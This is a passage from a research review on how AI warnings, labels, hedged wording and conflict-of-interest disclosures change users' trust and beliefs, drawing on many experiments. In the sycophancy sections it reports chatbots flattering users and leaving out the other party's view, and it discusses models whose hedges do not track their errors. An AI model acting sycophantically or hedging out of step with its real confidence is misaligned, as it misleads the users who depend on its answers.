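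This difference may depend on whether people had an earlier opinion or choice to fall back on. Someone arguing about housing policy had an opinion before the conversation, and a warning gave them a reason to keep it. Someone choosing a book usually had no earlier choice. People in the sycophancy experiment probably did have an opinion, but it was likely to be the one the chatbot was praising. The autocomplete experiment fits this explanation less well, because its participants had given their opinions weeks before and the warning still failed. They may not have had those opinions clearly in mind when they started writing, but no experiment has tested this.

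Finally, a warning may fail because it doesn't supply what the answer left out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the sycophantic model was significantly less likely than the non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. A banner can make the user distrust the chatbot, but the user still hasn't heard the other side. Similarly, someone who learns that a water-filter company runs the chatbot may well become suspicious but still buy the filter, because they don't know the town is giving out free water.

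## Labels that make users reject accurate answers

A warning that makes a chatbot less persuasive helps users only when the chatbot is wrong or its argument is misleading. When the chatbot is right, a warned user may keep a mistaken belief they would otherwise have given up. This has happened with warnings about political bias and, less clearly, with labels saying that an AI wrote the text.

### A warning about the other party

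*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people would still accept a correction from ChatGPT after reading that it was biased against their party. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the consensus view among academic economists as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

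Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens.

| Screen | Content | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about AI | 1.20 |
| Undirected warning | No AI is perfectly neutral, but companies work to reduce bias | About 1.17 |
| Light partisan warning | ChatGPT's training data leans toward the other party | 0.93 |
| Strong partisan warning | The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 |

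In the strong version, Republicans read that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups saw a photo of Altman with a politician from the other party.

The strong warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% interval: 16 to 40%) and the light one by 23% (9 to 35%). Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The partisan warnings also made people rate ChatGPT's arguments as less persuasive and made them less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

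The undirected warning had no detectable effect on persuasion, although the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 17%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more. This doesn't prove that people respond only when they know the direction of a bias, because the undirected warning was also much milder. It described ChatGPT's answers as "helpful tools", so it may have reassured people as much as it warned them.

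### Whether users were wrong to resist

If the economists are right, the partisan warnings made participants' trust worse calibrated. About two-thirds of the people who saw no warning still agreed with their misconception to some extent after hearing the case against it. Participants trusted ChatGPT too little on these topics even without a warning, and the warnings reduced that trust further.

The warnings also contained little information about the answers. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, but both talked to the same model with the same instructions. The facts and photos in the warnings were real, but the researchers chose them based on the reader's party. Any slant in the training data mattered less than usual because the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to defend the economists' consensus, whichever party it favored.

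Participants couldn't know this, and it is reasonable to discount a source that may be biased. But how much to discount it should depend on the argument. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, then reads its argument *against* rent control. A left-leaning source has no partisan reason to oppose rent control, so the warning should make the argument more convincing. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion even among people whose misconception was out of line with their party's position. These participants apparently took the warning as a reason to resist ChatGPT whatever it argued.

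After the strong warning, participants wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. The researchers measured how argumentative and dismissive people were by having another model compare pairs of transcripts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw something similar when they showed people a campaign chatbot's instructions. Of those who saw the instructions, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate. So here too the notice weakened persuasion that rested mostly on true statements, though true statements can still add up to a one-sided case.

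DiGiuseppe and Robison think their results fit motivated reasoning better than careful thought, meaning that participants looked for ways to defend what they already believed. Careful thought can also lead people to argue back, but people who weigh good arguments carefully should still find them convincing.

All of this assumes that the economists are right, which is safer to assume on some topics than on others. Whether tax cuts raise enough revenue to pay for themselves is a factual question. On trade deficits, however, participants had to choose between a statement that deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave, and a statement that they "aren't automatically bad", and a sensible person could see some truth in both.

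If the consensus is wrong, the warning protected people from a false belief. The strong warning would stop about 123 out of 1,000 people from abandoning their original view. If it works equally well against true and false arguments, and ChatGPT is right nine times out of ten, the warning would do more good than harm only if adopting a false belief were more than nine times as harmful as missing a true one. ChatGPT never defended a falsehood in the experiment, so the warning might work better or worse against false arguments than this calculation assumes.

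### AI labels on true and false text

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested a label on both true and false content. They showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

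On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points but raised that of false posts by about 0.7. Participants rated accurate posts about 0.8 points above false ones without the notice, but with it they could no longer tell the two apart and rated them about the same.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims seem more factual, but also as cold, which counts against a good explanation. A simpler possibility is that readers paid less attention to the post and more to the label, which was the same for both kinds of post. The word "detected" may also have suggested that somebody had checked the content.

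This result needs to be replicated because it comes from only eight posts, and the researchers deliberately picked false ones that people found fairly unconvincing, which left plenty of room for their ratings to rise. Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study with the same pattern. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images lowered belief in both true and false claims, and Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label didn't change how accurate people thought a message was.

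A British experiment is a better guide to how much an AI label usually makes readers doubt an accurate text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 adults, while most research on AI labels relies on people who volunteer for online surveys. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. About half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

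Some participants read an article that gave only the benefits of a basic income, while others read one that also covered the drawbacks. The note lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount for both articles, so there was no sign that it made people especially wary of the more slanted one.

The drop was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, at an estimated 0.08 points compared with about 0.24 without it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the drop, but they suspect it made AI writing seem more normal. They ran the study in mid-2024, when about half the public had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the same label would probably cause a smaller drop today.

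### Early disclosure and late discovery

A developer might be tempted to leave labels off if they can make people undervalue good content. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, compared the harm from labeling early with the harm from getting caught without a label. The researchers showed 1,500 Americans four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and strep throat. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had produced the posts. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had generated or edited them. Others saw no label, but read afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such messages and decided not to disclose it.

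The early label made the messages slightly less credible, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and reduced what people learned from them. Long and colleagues put this loss at 17%, but that figure is the fall in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, and from that level the label would lower their score by about three percentage points, or a quarter of a question in a test of eight. Distraction probably doesn't explain the loss, because a similar badge denying the use of AI had no such effect. The messages were just as good with the label as without it, so people had no reason to learn less from them.

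Late discovery lowered the CDC's trustworthiness rating by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, while the early label lowered it by 0.01. *The transparency dilemma* reports a similar difference across several experiments. Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but exposure by a third party reduced it more. Schilke, one of the researchers, calls such exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned" in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

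Long and colleagues' groups differed in more than timing, because people in the late group also learned that the CDC had chosen to hide its use of AI. It is reasonable to lose trust in an organisation that hides things. Many critics of Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard likewise objected more to Anthropic's secrecy than to the restriction. Most of the harm from an early label falls on users, who undervalue good content, while late discovery shifts more of the harm to the developer. A developer who doesn't expect discovery therefore has little incentive to label.

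### Why some warnings change minds

The partisan warnings weakened ChatGPT's influence even though its arguments were probably sound. Users had better reason to be suspicious in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* and in Salvi and colleagues' study, yet the banners in the first and the "Sponsored" labels in the second had no significant effect on what people believed or chose. Unlike those labels, the partisan warnings named a political opponent and a direction of bias, and came before conversations about politics. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the comparison below is an inference across studies with different chatbots, participants and measures.

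| Warning | Names an opponent | States a direction | Political topic | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against the user's party | Yes | Yes | Yes | −28% (strong), −23% (light) |
| Bias with no stated direction | No | No | Yes | None detected |
| Card quoting a campaign chatbot's instructions | No | Yes | Yes | −54% |
| Warning that AI can be prompted to persuade | No | No | Yes | −48% |
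| Banner about sycophancy | No | Yes | No | No significant change |
| "Sponsored" labels on books | No | Yes | No | −17%, not significant |

A warning can reduce persuasion without naming an opponent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a card with no mention of a rival party, and Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning with no mention of anyone. Each cut persuasion by about half. Stating the direction of the influence isn't enough to reduce persuasion, since the book buyers could see exactly which books the chatbot was promoting.

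Every warning that clearly worked was about politics, but a political subject isn't enough either. The undirected warning failed even though it covered the same economic topics as the partisan warnings, and warnings about sycophancy have also failed in political discussions. Recognising even a partisan bias may not protect people from it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that Fisher and colleagues found that politically biased chatbots changed people's opinions and budget choices, sometimes against their own party's leaning, and that noticing the bias made little difference.

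Two other explanations fit the results in the table better. One is how serious the accusation was. Orchinik and Rand's warning and the undirected warning were both general, but Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility of manipulation, while the undirected warning emphasised the companies' efforts to be fair.

The other explanation is that people heed a warning more readily when it lets them keep their opinion, as it did for everyone in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results give this explanation only limited support. Opponents of a policy argued back more than supporters, but the card increased arguing by a similar amount in both groups. If the explanation is right, the most effective warnings are those that help users keep their existing beliefs, even mistaken ones.

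### Policy labels as partisan cues

A notice that political rules shaped an answer could have the same effect as a partisan warning. Trump's order on "woke AI" gives companies that sell models to federal agencies a reason to publish such notices. Suppose an agency employee asks whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and the assistant correctly answers that they usually don't, with the notice "Political guidelines shaped this response" below the answer.

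The guidelines behind a labeled answer may have required only a neutral tone and a mention of the main counterargument. But a Republican might suspect that a left-leaning company wrote them, while a Democrat might suspect that the company was trying to please Trump. Either could use the label to dismiss any part of the answer they disliked. If the guidelines didn't make the answer worse, any loss of trust in it is an over-correction.

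Naming the rule's author would remove some of this guesswork, but it could also divide users, as the state-media tags seem to have done. If the label named a party, that party's opponents might trust the answer too little and its supporters too much. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only the opponents' reaction, since nobody in their experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

Labels for other kinds of policy should carry less of this risk. When Claude's users see a notice that a weaker model answered a chemistry question, they have reason to expect more mistakes but no obvious political side to take.

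## Hedged wording as a label inside the answer

An assistant can also express doubt in the answer itself, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Users are less likely to miss such a hedge than a banner or a grey box, because they have to read it to get to the answer. But the hedge doesn't show whether the model lacks evidence or a rule requires it to sound cautious.

### Ignorance or caution

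Suppose the health insurer from the first section tells its chatbot to express doubt about every medical statement. The person living by the river reads these two sentences:

- "I'm not sure, but your headaches may come from the solvent."
- "I'm not sure, but boiling the water may not make it safe."

The doubt about the headaches is real, since headaches have many causes. But boiling doesn't make water containing toxic chemicals safe, and the model could say so firmly. It hedges there only because of the insurer's rule. A user who takes both hedges as signs that the model is unsure may boil the water and drink it.

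If half of all hedged answers express real doubt and are right 50% of the time, and the other half carry a prescribed hedge and are right 95% of the time, then 72.5% of hedged answers are right overall. A user who has 72.5% confidence in every hedged answer is calibrated on average, but trusts the doubtful answers 22.5 percentage points too much and those with a prescribed hedge too little by the same amount.

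Most people seem to take hedges to mean that the AI doesn't know the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 186 people why a medical search assistant had hedged some of its answers. 102 thought it couldn't answer properly, for instance because it found conflicting information, and ten blamed the difficulty of the question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or was "programmed not to dispense medical advice". In fact, the researchers had added the hedges to randomly chosen answers.

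### Random hedges that still helped

Kim and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Of these people, 290 saw answers from an AI assistant adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" on half the answers, and another saw an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could look things up.

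| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

The hedge "I'm not sure, but" significantly increased people's accuracy, mainly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers. An impersonal version of the hedge had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

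This improvement is surprising because random hedges contain no information about which answers are wrong. When half the answers are correct, rejecting more of them at random doesn't change the number of right decisions. Participants must therefore have got their information elsewhere, most likely by checking the answers. In the "I'm not sure, but" group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI.

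Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that this experiment found hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues' figures contradict that. The confusion may come from a comparison within the "I'm not sure, but" group, whose members were about as accurate on questions with a hedged answer (75.7%) as on the rest (73.6%). The hedges apparently made these people more careful with all answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge.

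People in this group were also less willing to use the assistant again, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

The effect of hedged wording depends heavily on the phrase and the setting. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". In Kim and colleagues' study, participants still agreed with 73% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, but" or a similar phrase. Those answers came with an explanation and links to sources, which may have offset the hedge.

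### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and an AI sees 24 similar pieces. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the AI picks one and reports what it has done. In the recordings, the person could not see which piece the AI had picked.

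The researchers showed these recordings to 210 British adults, who judged each move as if they had given the instruction. They could accept it, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions. The table's last column shows how often people accepted a correct move or declined a wrong one, calculated from the share of moves that were correct (36.4%).

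| Version | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

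With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot, because they could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. Adding well-placed hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board.

The researchers put these hedges on about half the wrong moves and never on a correct one, which they could do only because they already knew the answers. For a more realistic version, they asked the model in a separate request how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one. They added a hedge wherever its probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 moves that received a hedge this way, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%.

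The next table compares acceptance of the same moves by people who saw only the description and by people who also saw hedges.

| Move | Description only | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges on wrong moves only** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Correct, without a hedge | 79% | 74% |
| **Hedges based on the model's uncertainty** | | |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
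| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Correct, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

Badly placed hedges were harmful because people reacted more strongly to hedges on correct moves, where acceptance fell by 38 points, than on wrong moves, where it fell by 16. Someone who judged all 42 hedged moves would have declined about five more wrong moves, but also about five more correct ones. If these reactions stayed the same, and accepting a wrong move were as harmful as declining a correct one, more than about 70% of hedged moves would have to be wrong for hedges to improve decisions on those moves.

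About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have had almost the same precision as the model's 69%. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's uncertainty barely changed. The model often switched to a similar piece and was about as confident as before. A chatbot that confuses two solvents with similar names might also be confident in its wrong answer.

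The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, and people told right moves from wrong ones significantly better with well-placed hedges than with the model's own. The model's own hedges made the AI sound significantly less confident than the description alone did, but they did not significantly change which moves people accepted or how well they told right moves from wrong ones. The fall from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. The rise from 56% to 62% resembles the implied truth effect but is too small to establish that effect here.

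Participants were also judging recordings, so declining a correct move had no consequences for them. In a live conversation, they could have asked the AI a question and used its reply. They also knew which piece they had asked for, whereas someone asking about solvents usually has nothing comparable to check the answer against.

### How well models' hedges track their errors

In ordinary use, models rarely hedge when they should. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), from November, found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was a reason for more doubt, but its absence was little reassurance. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

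Some of the questions left out information that the models needed. Only 5.7% of the answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption, and the rest treated the question as complete. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones.

Users might still learn to read a particular model's hedges if it used each phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They averaged these estimates for each phrase, such as "I think".

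Average confidence was similar across different phrases, and the same phrase went with different levels of confidence on different tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence to within 11 points on new questions of the same kind, but the error grew to 26 points on other kinds. Models ranked phrases fairly consistently from least to most confident, but for most models this consistency depended largely on the difference between hedging and not hedging. Someone who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about history could therefore misread the same word in its medical advice.

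A model may describe a prediction poorly even when it has the right number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models, most of them small, to describe simulated predictions using a fixed list of phrases. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers. They were especially poor at describing how certain a prediction was. The subject alone, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations, could change how well the words matched the numbers.

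Readers' interpretations of hedges add further imprecision. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence various hedged answers expressed. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and readers of the same answer sometimes gave ranges that didn't overlap. Japanese speakers also read confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did. The same prescribed hedge, translated for a global product, could therefore lower trust more in some countries than in others.

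### Giving users the model's confidence

A model's internal confidence is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than its wording is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their explanations. The models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' confidence.

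The researchers then had the models write versions that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. But this did not improve the readers' own answers to multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could look for a better answer, which probably explains why even random hedges helped them.

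Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. If a rule makes a model add a hedge and several paragraphs of explanation, the explanation might therefore raise readers' trust while the hedge lowers it.

An interface can show confidence separately from the wording, but this may also lower trust overall. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 Americans rated answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some saw orange highlighting on passages where the AI had low confidence, and others saw this plus green highlighting on high-confidence passages. Both groups trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them, but the drop was larger with orange alone.

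People rated each answer as a whole, so they may still have trusted the green passages more than the orange ones. But people who saw the highlighting clicked on fewer results and spent less time on the answers than people who saw none. The highlighting may have made them lose interest, whereas Kim and colleagues' hedges prompted people to check.

More detailed displays don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them detect errors. A more structured display that marked uncertainty in relations reduced link clicks and web searches. Its users reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty, so they may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

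### When a safety rule adds the hedges

Rules written for safety or liability usually depend on a question's subject, which may have little to do with the chance of error. The figures in *Wrong with Confidence* give a rough idea of how much such a rule could weaken a hedge as a warning. They imply that about 44% of the answers in that test were wrong. Suppose a rule then adds hedges to some of the remaining answers, whether or not they are right.

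| Share of unhedged answers to which the rule adds a hedge | Share of all answers with a hedge | Hedged answers that are wrong | Other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 25% | 56% | 40% |
| 50% | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 92% | 45% | 40% |

If the model already hedges a share *t* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right answers, and the rule adds a hedge to a share *c* of the unhedged answers in each group, the difference between the hedged shares of wrong and right answers falls from *t* − *f* to (1 − *c*)(*t* − *f*). A rule that covers half the unhedged answers therefore halves the difference, even if the model's own hedges are as good as before.

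Users who keep discounting hedged answers as much as before will reject more sound ones, as Poelitz and colleagues' participants seem to have done when hedges were badly placed. If users learn to ignore hedges instead, they will also miss the real warnings. A hedging rule does less damage if it covers subjects on which the model makes more mistakes, because a hedge is then some indication that the answer may be wrong.

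A rule could also make hedged answers more reliable than confident ones. It might require doubt about well-established medical facts while the model answers obscure historical questions, on which it is less reliable, with complete confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people repeatedly predict whether an AI was right after seeing its confidence. Participants learned to correct for an AI that was generally overconfident or underconfident, but many struggled when higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. Chatbot users would probably struggle more, since they rarely learn which answers were wrong.

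A developer may still want people to check an answer that is probably right, because a mistake would do serious harm. Kim and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since random hedges improved accuracy without making people worse at recognising correct answers. But half of that assistant's answers were wrong, so there was often an error to find. If 95% had been right, most checks would only have confirmed the answer. And when the answer is a warning, as with the advice to boil the water, a hedge makes people more likely to choose the dangerous option.

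## Whether disclosure licenses more bias in the adviser

Most experiments on labels keep the advice the same and vary only the label. Outside the laboratory, the adviser usually knows about the label and may change the advice because of it. If a label makes users a little more sceptical but the adviser responds by making the advice much more biased, users could end up worse off than with no label.

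### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence that disclosure can license more bias in advisers comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Working as advisers or estimators, 147 students valued six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

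One group of advisers earned money on the same terms as the estimators, so both wanted accurate estimates. The other advisers had a conflict of interest: they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In half of the conflicted groups, the estimator could read about this conflict in a line of large bold type under the advice. The remaining estimators learned nothing about their adviser's pay. Advisers also privately wrote down their own estimate of each jar's value, with a small bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare their advice with their beliefs.

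| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

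With disclosure, conflicted advisers raised their advice by another $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical, and their estimates averaged $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. This extra discount of $2.67 offset only two-thirds of the extra exaggeration, so estimates rose by $1.33. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more.

Of these differences, the increases in advice and in estimators' errors were statistically significant. The increases in discounting and in the estimates themselves were not, and the changes in earnings narrowly missed significance.

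People also tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. The inflated advice happened to cancel this tendency, so the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right. But individual estimates were further from the truth, because some were much too high and others much too low. To remove the effect of this coincidence, the researchers also compared people's estimates with the private valuations of advisers who shared the estimators' interest. By that standard, disclosure significantly increased estimators' errors, from $4.52 to $6.20, and significantly reduced what they would have earned.

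Robertson repeated the estimators' half of the experiment online for *Biased Advice*, using made-up advisers whose suggestions matched the original averages. Errors again grew with disclosure, from $4.85 to $6.49. This confirms that people don't discount exaggerated advice enough, but because the advisers were made up, it doesn't test whether disclosure makes real advisers exaggerate. Robertson also asked some people to value the jars without any advice, and their average error was $11.65, much larger than that of people who received inflated advice with a warning.

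In a second, more realistic experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked 261 people to advise on or estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds, and those who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but they still earned less than estimators who received no disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) in *The Limits of Transparency*.

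### Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why an adviser might exaggerate more after disclosure. *Moral licensing* means that advisers feel freer to give biased advice once the other person knows about the bias, because misleading someone who has been warned may seem fair. *Strategic exaggeration* means that advisers inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it after disclosure. An adviser who wants the estimator to write $20 and expects them to take off a fifth will suggest $25.

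Disclosure can license more bias only in advisers whose scruples were holding them back, but any adviser who expects a discount might exaggerate to offset it. We can't tell from the coin-jar results which happened. If estimators had taken $6.02 off any advice, conflicted advisers could have kept the average estimate at $16.81 by suggesting $22.83. They suggested $24.16, more than they needed, but they may have expected a larger discount.

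Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, therefore tested the two mechanisms separately. In Loewenstein and colleagues' summary of the results, the evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought estimators would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first.

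That finding is about what people consider acceptable, not what they do. It makes licensing a plausible explanation for the coin-jar results, but it does not show how much of the extra $4.00 is due to licensing.

Research on moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after a good deed, also suggests caution. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a review by Rotella, Jung and Chinn that pooled many experiments, found a small overall effect, with strong support only when somebody was watching the participants. It concludes that licensing has more to do with reputation than with self-image. If the same is true of disclosure, advisers exaggerate more because disclosing makes their advice easier to defend to others, not because they feel less guilty. This explanation would apply better to companies, since they have reputations but don't feel guilt.

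### Trusting advice less and following it more

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment with 240 people at a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh. Half chose between two lotteries, with advice from the other half. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But some advisers would win something only if the chooser took lottery B. The adviser handed over a written recommendation and the full list of prizes, then watched the chooser decide.

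When the conflict was secret, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery, die B. When the adviser had written "it is in my interest that you choose die B", 76% did. Advisers recommended B somewhat more often with disclosure (88% against 77%), but this difference was not significant and can't explain the rise. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, the share who took it increased from 53% to 81%. Those who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less than those who didn't, but felt more uncomfortable turning it down.

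Sah and colleagues argue that the disclosure works as a request for a favour, since both people now know what the adviser wants. Refusing may also seem like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The choosers could see every prize, so the advice did not need to mislead them about the lotteries.

The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people chose in private, and when they could change their minds later. Chatbot users usually read the answer alone and can put off the decision, and the label often comes from the interface rather than the assistant. The pressure is therefore likely to be weaker for them, although someone attached to a companion chatbot might still feel reluctant to disappoint it.

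### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not choose how they earned money. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether disclosure works better when advisers can avoid a conflict.

In their first experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, learned exactly how many were filled in, and advised a partner who could see only nine of the dots. The partner earned $5 for an accurate estimate, and the adviser earned $5 or $10 if the partner's estimate was too high. Advisers exaggerated by 29 dots on average without disclosure and by 92 with it. This matches the coin-jar result, and here the advisers could not have believed their inflated figures.

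In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if their partner's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When advisers knew their partner would learn about the conflict, only 33% chose it. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who estimated accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Conflicted advisers earned more on average, so those who refused the conflict weren't just choosing the more profitable option. Most of them gave ethical reasons for refusing.

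Disclosure also did not make the advisers who still accepted a conflict exaggerate significantly more. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to exaggerate when a conflict is imposed on them but find it harder to excuse one they chose. However, only 17 advisers in this experiment accepted a conflict they would have to disclose, so it could have missed a moderate licensing effect.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 23% when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure probably lowered acceptance partly because partners were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, a notice that chatbot users rarely get.

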